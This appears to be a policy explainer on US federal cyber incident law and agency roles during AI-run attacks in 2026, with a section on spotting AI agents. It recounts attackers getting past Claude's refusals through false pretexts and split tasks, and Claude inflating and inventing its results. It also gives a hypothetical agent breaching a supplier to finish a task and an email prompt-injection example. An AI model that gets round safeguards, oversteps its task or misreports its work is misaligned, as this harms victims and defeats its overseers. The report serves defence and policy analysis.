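# Federal Cyber Incident Authorities in an AI-Driven Cyber Crisis

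## The agencies, the rules and the kinds of AI-driven attack

Federal cyber incident authorities are the laws, presidential directives and agency orders under which the United States government responds to attacks on computer networks. The central document, Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), names the agencies that lead the response. President Barack Obama issued it in July 2016. The system also includes orders that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can give to other civilian agencies, a 2022 law that will require many companies to report serious incidents, and a good deal of voluntary cooperation with industry. Most of this system predates AI systems that can carry out an attack largely on their own.

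The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers, or is about to endanger, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computer systems, the equipment they control or the information they hold. A cyber incident is significant if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties or public health and safety. Related incidents can meet that test together even if none would alone, which matters when one attacker can strike hundreds of small targets at once. Neither definition requires a human attacker or an intention to do harm.

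An intrusion is entry into a computer system without permission, often with a stolen password or through a flaw in the software. A vulnerability is a flaw that an outsider can use in this way. A patch is the software maker's fix, and it protects only those who install it. Once a patch is published, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, so defenders need to install the patch before attackers use what they find. PPD-41 allows officials to treat a vulnerability as a cyber incident even before anyone has broken in.

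### Who does what

PPD-41 splits the response by task and gives each task to a different agency. Five bodies matter most:

- CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency within the Department of Homeland Security, leads asset response, which means helping victims protect and restore their systems.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) leads threat response, which means investigating the attacker and disrupting the attack.
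- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, leads intelligence support: it pulls together what those agencies know about the threat and identifies what they are missing.
- The National Cyber Director, who works in the White House, prepares the government's response in advance and sees that agencies rehearse and update their plans.
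- The Sector Risk Management Agencies, or sector agencies, are the departments responsible for particular industries, such as the Department of Energy for electricity, and they advise on what an attack would do to their industry and help its companies respond.

The most detailed account of these roles is CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a public-comment draft of the plan that puts PPD-41 into practice. Under the draft, CISA keeps teams that hunt for intruders in a victim's network and help remove them, but the teams come "upon request". Besides making arrests, the FBI tells organisations about break-ins they have not noticed, supplies decryption tools if it has them, and helps freeze and recover stolen money.

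CISA's remit excludes military and intelligence networks. US Cyber Command leads the response on the Pentagon's networks, and a separate coordination centre does so for the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) rewrote the rules for these national security systems in June 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, a government contracting news site, the memorandum lets the director of the National Security Agency issue emergency directives for them. If an attack spread from a civilian department to a military one, the two departments would therefore take orders from different officials.

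The National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates digital policy across the government (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). Sean Cairncross left that post in November 2026. President Donald Trump then nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him and put Jay Clayton in charge until the Senate votes on her nomination (Geller, 2026, *US intelligence chief gets additional role as acting national cyber director*). Clayton is also Director of National Intelligence and leads the president's AI task force. The statute on the cyber director gives the holder no power to direct intelligence operations (GovInfo), so any authority Clayton has over them comes from his job as Director of National Intelligence. CISA also had no permanent head on 20 November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon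 CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*), though Trump had already nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir (Nextgov/FCW headline, November 2026).

PPD-41 has ODNI provide intelligence support through the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center. In August 2025, ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on its reorganisation called that office redundant and announced that its core functions would move elsewhere in ODNI. ODNI must still provide the support, but officials who follow the directive's text may contact an office that no longer does this work.

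A more basic criticism is that nobody is in overall charge. Ihme, Boling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland?*, an article from the Army War College's press, that the lack of a single lead agency weakens the response. Defenders of the split usually point out that no one agency has all the powers and skills a serious incident calls for. The FBI can investigate crimes but does not rebuild networks, and the reverse is true of CISA. This explains why several agencies must take part, but not why none of them can settle a disagreement.

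### Who can be compelled

What these agencies can achieve depends on whom they can order to act. Four kinds of instrument appear throughout the response, and they differ greatly in force.

A statute is a law that Congress has passed. It can bind anyone in the country, including private companies, and set penalties for breaking it. Congress often leaves the details to an agency, as it did with the 2022 reporting law. The duty then takes effect only after the agency writes a regulation, which can take years.

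A presidential directive instructs the president's own officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) explains that executive orders, the best-known kind, typically tell officials how to run their agencies and affect private citizens only indirectly, by changing how those officials carry out the law. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* holds that the two have the same legal effect and that both remain in force after the president who signed them leaves office, until a later president acts. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's powers under the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated. PPD-41 can therefore tell the FBI to lead an investigation but cannot make an electricity company let the FBI into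 its control room, and it expressly leaves every agency's existing authorities unchanged.

Directives are also easy to change. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported in December that the White House planned to re-examine PPD-41, but it does not seem to have published a replacement. If Congress wrote the arrangement into statute, a later president could not undo it alone.

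CISA can issue two kinds of orders to federal civilian agencies. An emergency directive requires them to act at once against a known or suspected threat, while a binding operational directive sets lasting security requirements. A statute makes both binding, and CISA's draft plan lists compliance with emergency directives among the duties of any civilian agency under attack. Banks and hospitals can follow the directives but are not required to.

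Voluntary playbooks are at the bottom. They describe who should call whom, what information to share and what help to expect, and a company that ignores one breaks no law. CISA has published a playbook for AI security incidents. The national response plan is also voluntary for everyone outside the federal government.

This ranking matters more because the government does not own most of the systems that attackers are likely to hit. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that private companies own and operate most of the country's critical infrastructure, including power grids, hospitals, banks and telephone networks. These companies do not have to cooperate with the government during an attack, except in some regulated industries or where contracts or national emergency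 powers require it.

If an intruder gets inside a privately owned power company, CISA can warn the company, offer a team and publish advice. The company decides whether to accept the team and whether to disconnect the affected machines, and it pays for the repair. Under PPD-41, the government will typically play no part in how a private victim manages the effects on its own business. This arrangement has some merit, because the engineers who run a plant know better than a visiting official what will happen if they switch part of it off. It works less well when a company's delay puts its neighbours at risk and nobody can order it to hurry. The FBI can ask a court for a warrant, but that only helps investigators get evidence and does not get a vulnerability patched.

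The companies that build AI models are also private. If attackers use a company's model, that company may hold the best evidence of what the attackers did, but CISA has no more authority to direct the AI company's network than it has to direct the power company's.

### How AI enters an incident

An AI model by itself only produces output such as text or computer code. An AI agent is a model that a program has connected to tools. The program sends the model a goal, and the model returns a next step, such as a command to run on a computer. The program carries out that step, sends the result back to the model, and gets another step. This loop can continue for hours without a person watching. Several agents can also divide a task, with one searching for vulnerabilities while another tries stolen passwords.

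Much of what the government might ask of an AI developer in a crisis is possible only if the model is hosted, meaning that it runs on computers the developer or a cloud company controls and customers send it requests over the internet. The host can keep records of those requests, notice suspicious ones and close the account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer then cannot see how people use the model and has no account to close. Users can retrain it to remove its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

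AI can figure in an incident in four ways.

AI can help human attackers, who carry out the attack themselves and use a model for parts of it. For example, a thief asks a chatbot to write an email that tricks a hospital clerk into giving up a password, then logs in himself and copies patients' records. Investigators would treat this much like any other computer crime, though the thief may get more done than he could before.

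In an AI-run attack, people choose the target and start the attack, but AI agents carry out most of the steps. For example, a gang might tell its agents to break into sixty water utilities overnight and find in the morning that they have got into nine. There is still someone to arrest, but the speed and the number of simultaneous victims are new, and the gang may not know exactly which machines its agents entered.

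An undirected AI attack is an intrusion by an AI system into a target that nobody told it to attack. For example, a firm asks an agent to finish a software test, and the agent breaks into a supplier's server to get a password it needs. The damage to the supplier is the same as if a criminal had done it, but the firm meant no harm and may be as surprised as the supplier. The quickest remedy may be to call the firm and have it switch the agent off.

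Lastly, attackers may target the AI system itself. For example, a fraudster could hide instructions in an email so that a bank's AI assistant, on reading it, sends him customers' account details. Attackers might also steal a model's weights or corrupt its training data. Conventional software patches are poorly suited to these attacks, because developers often cannot point to a faulty line of code that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

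The boundaries between these kinds of attack are loose. An intrusion in which a person asks a model for help with every step is close to an AI-run attack. Attackers who take over a company's AI agent can use it against the company's customers, so the same system is first a target and then a tool for attacking others. In the first hours, responders will often see only that a network has an intruder, which could be a person or an AI. All four hypothetical cases would still count as cyber incidents under PPD-41, because each endangers systems or the data on them, regardless of who or what is behind it. The right response, and whom officials should call first, differ from case to case.

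### The order of the response

CISA's draft plan divides the work into two overlapping parts, detection and response. In an AI-driven crisis, officials would first try to establish whether an attack is under way and whether AI is running it, relying heavily on reports from victims. They would then decide which agencies lead and whether the incident is serious enough for PPD-41's special coordinating group. CISA would order federal civilian agencies to protect their own networks, but on private networks officials can mostly only advise and assist. They would also contact the developer of the AI model involved to exchange information and, if the model is hosted, to ask the developer to cut off the attackers' access. If they learn that nobody told the AI to attack, they would have to find whoever is operating it and get the AI stopped.

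## Establishing that an attack is being run by AI

An AI agent that breaks into a network uses much the same commands as a human intruder. The victim's systems record a login, a file transfer or a new account, but not whether a person or a program was behind it. Officials have to infer whether AI is running the attack from its pace and pattern, software the attackers left behind, or the records of the company whose model they used. Different organizations usually hold these different kinds of evidence.

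### What each organisation can see

The developer of a hosted model has the clearest view of whether AI is running an attack. Its records can include the attackers' requests, the model's replies and the account involved, so its staff may notice one customer targeting several victims at once. But attacks are hard to tell from legitimate work. Companies hire security firms to break into their networks and report the weaknesses (penetration testing), and a tester's requests to a model can look just like a criminal's. Account names can also mislead, because anyone using stolen login details would appear in the developer's records as the customer they were stolen from. Amazon caught attackers stealing login details for AI services at "industrial scale", according to *CISA Warns AI Agents Are Speeding Up Attacks on US Agencies* (Faisal, 2026).

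The victim has its logs, which automatically record logins, connections and changes on its systems, and the most useful information in them is timing. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) reports that investigators associate AI agents with fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and the use of newly discovered passwords and other credentials. Speed alone proves little, because ordinary scanning programs also send requests far faster than a person could. But an agent can read an error message and choose its next step in response, which a simple scanner working through a fixed list can't do.

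Suppose a hospital's log contains eleven failed requests to one server within nine seconds, each correcting the fault in the one before, and then a login with a password that was in a file on that server. The hospital would have good reason to suspect an AI agent, though no proof, because a person could not act that fast and a simple script would not have been able to interpret the file.

On site, CISA and FBI responders can copy a machine's disks and memory, search for files the attackers' software left, and compare what they find with other victims' cases. Under the national response plan, CISA's teams come only if the victim asks. The FBI has also learned what is on some of the attackers' servers, since its warning describes programs stored there.

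Some companies run decoys, machines with no real users that exist to attract intruders. Any visitor to a decoy is suspect, so staff do not have to separate attacks from ordinary traffic. Faisal reports that Amazon's decoys caught the theft of AI credentials and one other campaign between 3 October and 5 November 2026. Both used an attack tool called ARTEX.

### Anthropic's case from 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented example of a developer catching an AI-run attack. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers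 and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators picked the targets, and Claude then examined the targets' systems for weaknesses, often in several organisations in parallel. The operators stepped in at a few points to approve the move from looking to breaking in, authorise the use of stolen credentials, and decide which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

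By those figures, people accounted for somewhere between 1% and 14% of the time, but they made most of the important decisions. The 80 to 90% is therefore best read as a rough measure of how much of the work Claude did, not how much control it had.

The attackers got past Claude's refusals for a while by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences. They also divided the operation into small tasks, each of which looked harmless in isolation. Anthropic reports that the sustained activity gave them away. At its peak, their system made several requests a second, faster than anyone could type instructions. They also gave Claude far more data than it returned as text, a sign that it was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a human reader.

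Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Its report mentions no victim that had reported the attack first, and it gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot tell how long the attackers went unnoticed. Ten days was fast for an investigation of this size, but it would be slow for a government trying to stop agents that can move through a network in an afternoon.

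Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, so they lost some of the time they had saved. Errors like these might help a victim recognise an AI agent, since a careful human spy would be unlikely to attempt a burst of logins with made-up passwords.

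When the report came out, some security researchers reasonably objected that nobody else could check it. It names no victims and gives no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, so other organisations cannot search their own logs for the same group. Anthropic also does not publish the calculation behind its 80 to 90% figure, and it has a commercial interest in the subject, since the report ends by recommending AI for cyber defence. But the report is unflattering to Anthropic's own product, and victims often have good reasons to stay anonymous. The report is strong evidence that the campaign took place and relied heavily on Claude, but weaker evidence for the exact percentage.

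### When attackers run the model themselves

Most of the evidence in that case would have been unavailable if GTG-1002 had run an open-weight model on its own machines, because no developer would have held the requests and replies or a record linking the victims.

Investigators would still have the victims' logs and whatever the attackers left on the victims' machines. If the attackers rented computers, the rental company would have a customer record, though it might not know what the customer was running. The attackers' own server would be the best evidence. Anthropic reports that Claude kept detailed files throughout the campaign, listing the systems it had found, the credentials it had collected and the progress of each attack. An agent running on the attackers' server may well leave similar notes, but the server could be in a country whose police will not help.

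This blind spot worries Janet Egan and Michelle Nie, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (2026), they point out that Anthropic could see only what happened on its own platform. They add that the leading open-weight models come largely from China, so the US government cannot turn to their developers for help as it can to American companies.

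Running such a model still takes some skill. In *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026), Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint says that users of Russian-language forums are looking for tutors and uncensored models. He is watching for criminal services that would run everything for a fee. Such services would make attacks easier but would also put many attackers' records in one place, where police might be able to seize them.

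### The warnings of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, CISA issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that use AI agents to automate stages of an attack. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names five: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. CISA had already responded to "numerous" incidents involving these tools at federal civilian agencies, at state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and at critical infrastructure organisations.

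The number of attacks is unclear, and a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). Greig lists recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, among others, but these were not necessarily part of the wave of AI-run attacks. Otto reports a link to these frameworks in three cases: the Central Intelligence Agency, the Treasury, and the College Board, the nonprofit behind the SAT college entrance exam.

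On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. As recently as 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of patches software makers were issuing. The NCSC attributes the fall in attackers' costs largely to the wide availability of the frameworks, which attackers combine with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. A reseller's customers are hard to identify even when the model is hosted, because the developer may see only the reseller's account.

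In a post quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC says that none of the weaknesses attackers exploit are new and that the agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker could not already get. CISA likewise says that the frameworks increase attackers' speed and reach but do not change their techniques.

The NCSC's view that AI agents do what human attackers have always done fits most of the attacks seen in autumn 2026, but there are exceptions. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers ("allegedly", in Greig's account) used Cairn to find a zero-day, a flaw that is unpatched because the software's maker does not know about it, while breaking into several Asian universities. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest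 hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The NCSC's earlier view may not describe the next wave of attacks. Where it does hold, AI-run attacks are hard to recognize because only the agent's pace and software distinguish it from a human attacker.

The FBI followed on 5 December with a warning about "super intelligence". This is the official term for AI under an executive order (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*), and it does not mean the attackers have a superhuman machine. The FBI says attackers have used AI since at least October in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. It named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests.

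The FBI has given defenders some clues to search for. Programs that connect to a website usually send a label identifying themselves, and in ARTEX attacks that label may contain the word "artex". File names may contain it too, and new accounts may appear within seconds. Attackers can change these clues, and the FBI warns that some replace the label with reassuring words such as "authorized". The warning also includes 102 internet addresses, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). However, cloud companies reassign addresses, so a victim that blocks the whole list may cut off an innocent business. The frameworks also began as tools for security testers, so an "artex" label could come from a test that the organisation itself ordered.

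CISA and the FBI both want victims to cut off intruders faster, before the damage spreads. CISA tells organisations to approve and test containment steps, and decide who may take them, before an intrusion happens. The FBI goes further and wants basic steps, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected machines, to happen automatically, with staff reviewing them afterwards.

The argument for automatic containment is speed. Greig reports that Canadian officials dealt with incidents in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, who notes that an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to take a working system offline "can still take an hour". But with automatic containment, a false alarm could disconnect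 a hospital's records in the middle of a shift. That risk is a reason for the testing that CISA recommends, and it is why the approval has to come from someone who knows which systems the hospital can do without. Neither document requires anyone to do this.

### Whether the government can tell

Egan and Nie wrote in February 2026 that the US government has "no systematic way" to tell whether an attack resulted from novel AI capabilities or from more conventional methods. They argue that without knowing this, the government cannot adapt its defences or judge how dangerous new models are.

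In the autumn, the US government showed that it can recognise some AI-run attacks. CISA and the FBI identified AI agents in real incidents and described what they look like. Foreign agencies have done the same, sometimes in detail. Italy's cybersecurity agency found that one campaign used six AI agents, one of which coordinated the other five, according to Otto. The FBI's annual report on internet crime also has a new section on AI (Starks, 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*).

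Investigators mostly find the tools they already know. Faisal reports that of the AI attack infrastructure Canada's cyber centre identified worldwide, about 46% was associated with ARTEX, 28% with CyberStrikeAI and 14% with PentAGI. These shares cover only what the centre found, and it might have missed a group using its own framework and a private copy of an open-weight model. CISA has not published a standard test for AI involvement, a number of cases or an error rate, so nobody can say how many of the incidents it recorded as ordinary were run by AI.

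CISA also hears only about attacks that victims must report or choose to report. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) says that one aim of Countershift, a public awareness campaign the FBI launched on 30 November, is to make reporting simpler.

Egan and Nie's claim also covers the harder question of whether an AI did something that human attackers could not have done. Investigators can detect an agent from inhuman timing in a log, but they have to reconstruct the attack to learn whether the agent found a new kind of weakness or merely tried old ones quickly. Starks reports that the FBI's September 2026 strategy includes plans to use AI to sort large data sets and help work out who was responsible. This might shorten such investigations.

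Officials can also make the opposite mistake and see an attack where there is none, or overestimate the attacker's skill. When Australia's first online census crashed in 2016, people suspected a foreign spy service. Egan and Nie recount that months of investigation showed poor preparation had left the site open to an amateur attack. Something similar happened in the United States in November 2026, when outages hit Microsoft's services and several federal agencies. Skinner reports that officials attributed most of them to technical faults, although the Agriculture Department did have a security incident. Because people expect AI attacks, they will be tempted to blame AI for any large failure before the evidence is in.

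### The Cyber Safety Review Board and a proposed successor

Egan and Nie want a permanent body to investigate the role AI plays in real attacks. They would base it on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022 to examine serious incidents. The board's members came from federal agencies and private companies.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known case was a 2023 breach in which Chinese state-backed hackers got into Microsoft's cloud systems and read US government email. The board blamed "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors". Microsoft accepted responsibility and said it was working on all 16 of the board's recommendations. So the board could change a large company's behaviour by publishing its findings. But its members served part-time, it had little money, and it could not subpoena evidence. The Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025, as part of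 a wider move aimed at "eliminating the misuse of resources".

The proposed AI Security Review Board would have full-time members from government, industry and civil society who understand AI systems. It would have its own funding, the power to issue subpoenas and a duty to publish. The National Security Agency's AI security centre and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already work on related problems. Egan and Nie argue that the board would not duplicate them, because neither has subpoena power or focuses on investigating incidents and publishing the results.

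Subpoenas would help most where an American company holds the records. In a case like Anthropic's, the board could get and check the evidence behind the 80 to 90% figure, which would answer the critics. Subpoenas would help less with open-weight models, since there may be no company with usage records to hand over, and a subpoena would be little use against a foreign spy service. Egan and Nie nevertheless think the board would matter even more for these models. It could still collect logs from dozens of victims and look for patterns that no single victim would notice. Congress would have to pass a law to give the board subpoena power over private companies.

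A board like this reports after an incident, whatever its powers. It might have told CISA by now how reliable the signs of an AI agent are, but it would not help a responder who has to decide during an attack whether AI is running it.

### Repairs before attribution

A victim needs to know what to fix before it needs to know whether AI was involved. Someone has to find out how the intruder got in, which credentials are no longer safe and which machines to isolate, and the answers are often the same whoever the intruder was. Jason Bilnoski, a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, has said that AI-enabled attackers still exploit basic failures. He told Starks that "what will prevent the attacks in the next 18 months" is the same as what would have prevented yesterday's attacks.

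For a single victim in the first hour, the objection is mostly right. It is weaker for the government, which also has to consider other potential victims. If AI agents are running the attack, officials should expect it to reach more victims, and sooner, than a human team could. They may also be able to ask an AI developer to close the attackers' accounts, which would protect organisations that do not yet know they are targets.

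Knowing whether AI is running an attack matters most if nobody ordered the attack. Martin reports that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A victim could mistake this for ordinary theft. Changing the passwords would be sensible in either case, but if the intrusion came from a test, responders would also want to call whoever was running it.

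Responders can usually stop an attack and still find out what carried it out if they preserve the evidence before they clean up. CISA advises organisations to practise copying disks, files and memory quickly, and to store their logs on a separate system that an intruder cannot tamper with. Switching off a machine erases its memory, which may hold the only trace of the agent. A victim can instead stop the attack by disconnecting the infected server from the network and leaving it running.

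## Getting reports from victims under the 2022 reporting law

A private company that finds an AI agent in its network does not have to show CISA any of the evidence it preserves. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022 to change this, after a Senate committee complained that no single agency could see all the attacks on the country's critical infrastructure.

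CIRCIA will require many organisations to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. These duties start only on dates that CISA sets in a final rule, which the White House was still reviewing in November 2026. The rule CISA proposed in April 2024 is the best guide to the details Congress left to the agency, though the final version may differ.

### Who would have to report

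The statute applies to "covered entities" in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which include energy, water, health care and information technology, and it leaves CISA to define the term. The proposed rule, CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), gives two tests, and an organisation in one of these sectors has to meet only one of them. The size test takes in any organisation too big to count as a small business under federal standards, which vary by industry. The sector test takes in organisations of any size that meet one of 16 criteria. For example, it would apply to:

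- a water or sewage system that serves more than 3,300 people
- a hospital with at least 100 beds, or a small rural hospital that the government classes as "critical access"
- a state, local, tribal or territorial government with at least 50,000 residents
- a school district with at least 1,000 students
- a company that knowingly supplies information technology to the federal government.

In 2024, CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 organisations. It expected them to file 210,525 reports by the end of 2033, or about two for every three organisations. It put the total cost at $2.6 billion, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the government the rest. These estimates predate the wave of AI-run attacks in autumn 2026, so the number of reports could be much higher.

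### Which incidents count

Under the proposal, an organisation must report an incident that has at least one of four effects:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, such as a large theft of data or an intruder with lasting access to the network
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operations, such as a higher risk that a water plant releases a hazardous chemical
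- a disruption of the organisation's business or services, such as ransomware that locks a factory out of its control system
- unauthorised access through a supplier, such as a hacked cloud company or a tampered software update.

When an intruder gets in through a supplier, access alone is enough to require a report, even if the intruder takes nothing. Congress wanted CISA to see how far such attacks spread, because one hacked supplier can expose thousands of customers who each notice very little.

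Congress also told CISA to consider whether the attackers' tactics were sophisticated or new. CISA decided that this should make no difference. It argued that people should be warned about old tactics that still work, and that victims often cannot tell in the first few days whether a tactic is new. This choice suits AI-run attacks well, because British and American officials have found that AI agents mostly exploit familiar weaknesses. A rule that required new techniques would have missed many of the attacks in autumn 2026.

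A victim must report if it reasonably believes that the harm came from activity without lawful authority, even if it is not certain of the cause. The definition does not require a human attacker or intent to harm, so an intrusion by an AI system that nobody told to attack can also count.

### The deadlines

The 72 hours begin when the organisation "reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has occurred, which may be long after the intruder got in and some time after the first alert. To reach that belief, staff have to suspect both that someone acted without permission and that the effects are serious enough to report. They cannot wait to confirm who did it or how, because CISA wants to warn other organisations before they become victims.

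The U.S. Code forbids CISA's director to require these reports sooner than 72 hours. If AI agents made three days seem too long, Congress would have to amend the law, because CISA could not shorten the deadline by regulation. Victims may still choose to report earlier.

A victim that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack did too little damage to be reportable. For example, a company that pays criminals who threaten to knock its website offline would have to report the payment even if the website never went down. A victim that pays within the 72 hours it has to report an attack can cover both in a single report.

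First reports will often contain little, so CIRCIA also requires supplements. The victim must "promptly" send CISA any substantial new or different information until it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. The proposed rule would also require the victim to keep its relevant logs, malware samples, and copies of disks and memory for at least two years after its last required report, though it would not have to create records it never had. Keeping logs could matter a good deal for AI-run attacks, because the timing of log entries is often the best sign of an AI agent and investigators may not think to check it until later.

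CISA must immediately review each report to see whether the incident is connected to a continuing threat. If it is, CISA must quickly send out anonymised technical details that others can use to defend themselves. It must also make the information in each report available to the sector agencies and other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours.

### Enforcement and protection

If CISA has reason to believe, perhaps from a newspaper story, that a company has failed to report an incident, it first asks the company for information. If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA's director can issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, the director can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue in federal court. The court can punish further refusal as contempt.

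This process is slow compared with an attack that takes hours. The company has 72 hours to report and another 72 to answer CISA's request, so the earliest CISA could issue a subpoena is six days after the company recognised the incident. The law's enforcement section, available on GovInfo, sets no fine for a late or missing report. The proposed rule allows CISA to refer offenders to officials who can bar them from federal contracts, and anyone who knowingly lies in a report faces criminal penalties.

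CISA cannot use these powers against state, local, tribal or territorial governments. A city-owned water utility would have to report an attack, but CISA could not enforce the requirement. This is a large gap because local governments run many of the country's water systems.

The law also protects organisations that do report. Nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a report or use the report as evidence in court. The public cannot obtain it through a freedom of information request. Regulators cannot penalise a company using information they got solely from its report to CISA, and CISA must hide the victim's identity when it warns other companies. Customers whose data leaked can still sue over the leak itself and demand the company's other records.

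A company that waits for a subpoena is worse off, because the director can give prosecutors or regulators whatever the company hands over. This gives companies a reason to report on time even without a fine. But the law firm Cooley points out in *CISA opens notice and comment process on CIRCIA draft regulations* that the protection from regulators might not help companies that must also report to other agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), because those agencies would not have got the information "solely" from CISA.

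### The unfinished rule

Congress gave CISA until October 2025 to issue the final rule, and CISA missed the deadline. A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security added to the delay, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA held town halls in June 2026 to hear from industry again, and in July the government set a September target for publishing the rule.

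CISA sent the final text to the White House budget office on 1 October. The office has not released the text and was still reviewing it on 10 November. The cybersecurity lawyers Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) write in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that such a review can take up to 90 days, so this one could last until 30 December. The law firm Wiley writes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the office has often cleared final rules in a few weeks. CISA does not appear to have published the rule by 5 December. The duties may not start immediately on publication, because the rule will set its own starting dates.

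Until then, private companies and state and local governments report to CISA only if they choose to. CISA can protect what they send from public disclosure under a separate programme for infrastructure information. Other laws and rules may still require them to report elsewhere. When CISA wrote its proposal, more than three dozen federal reporting requirements were in force, and every state had a data breach law. CIRCIA will require federal agencies to pass the incident reports they receive to CISA within 24 hours, but this duty also has to wait for the final rule. If a bank told its regulator about an AI-run attack today, CIRCIA would not require the regulator to tell CISA.

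### Would a report mention AI?

On 9 November 2026 CISA released an expanded version of its online reporting form. The agency uses it to ask victims whether an incident involved malicious software, hacking techniques, an insider or social engineering (tricking people into helping the attacker). It also asks them to describe what they saw using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. CISA hopes the answers will help it connect attacks that would otherwise look separate. Mascellino mentions no question about AI in describing the form. In its announcement, CISA left open whether it will use this form once CIRCIA takes effect.

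Under the statute and the proposed rule, a victim must describe the affected systems, the attackers' methods, the vulnerabilities they used, the damage and the response so far, and must pass on anything that might identify the attackers. Neither text lists AI as something to report. A victim who suspected an AI agent could say so when describing the methods, but nothing would prompt a victim who had not considered the possibility. Classifying the methods with the ATT&CK catalogue would not reveal an agent either, because a stolen password goes under the same heading whether a person or an agent used it.

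Some of the required details could still reveal an agent. The proposal would require samples of malicious software and a timeline of how the compromised machines communicated with other systems. A precise timeline could show that an agent was working faster than a person could, but not if the victim gave only dates or rough times.

CISA could easily add a question about AI. The proposed rule requires victims to provide any other information requested on the online form. CIRCIA also exempts CISA from the main parts of the Paperwork Reduction Act, under which agencies normally need White House approval before asking the public new questions. A yes-or-no question about whether AI was involved would probably produce poor data, since few victims can tell. It would be better to ask what they observed, such as whether the intruder corrected failed commands within seconds.

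CISA could use the answers in its briefings to congressional leaders. Once the rule takes effect, it must brief them every month on the number of reports and on trends in attackers' techniques. With consistent data on AI, those briefings could begin to fill the gap in the government's knowledge that Egan and Nie described.

### What AI developers would have to report

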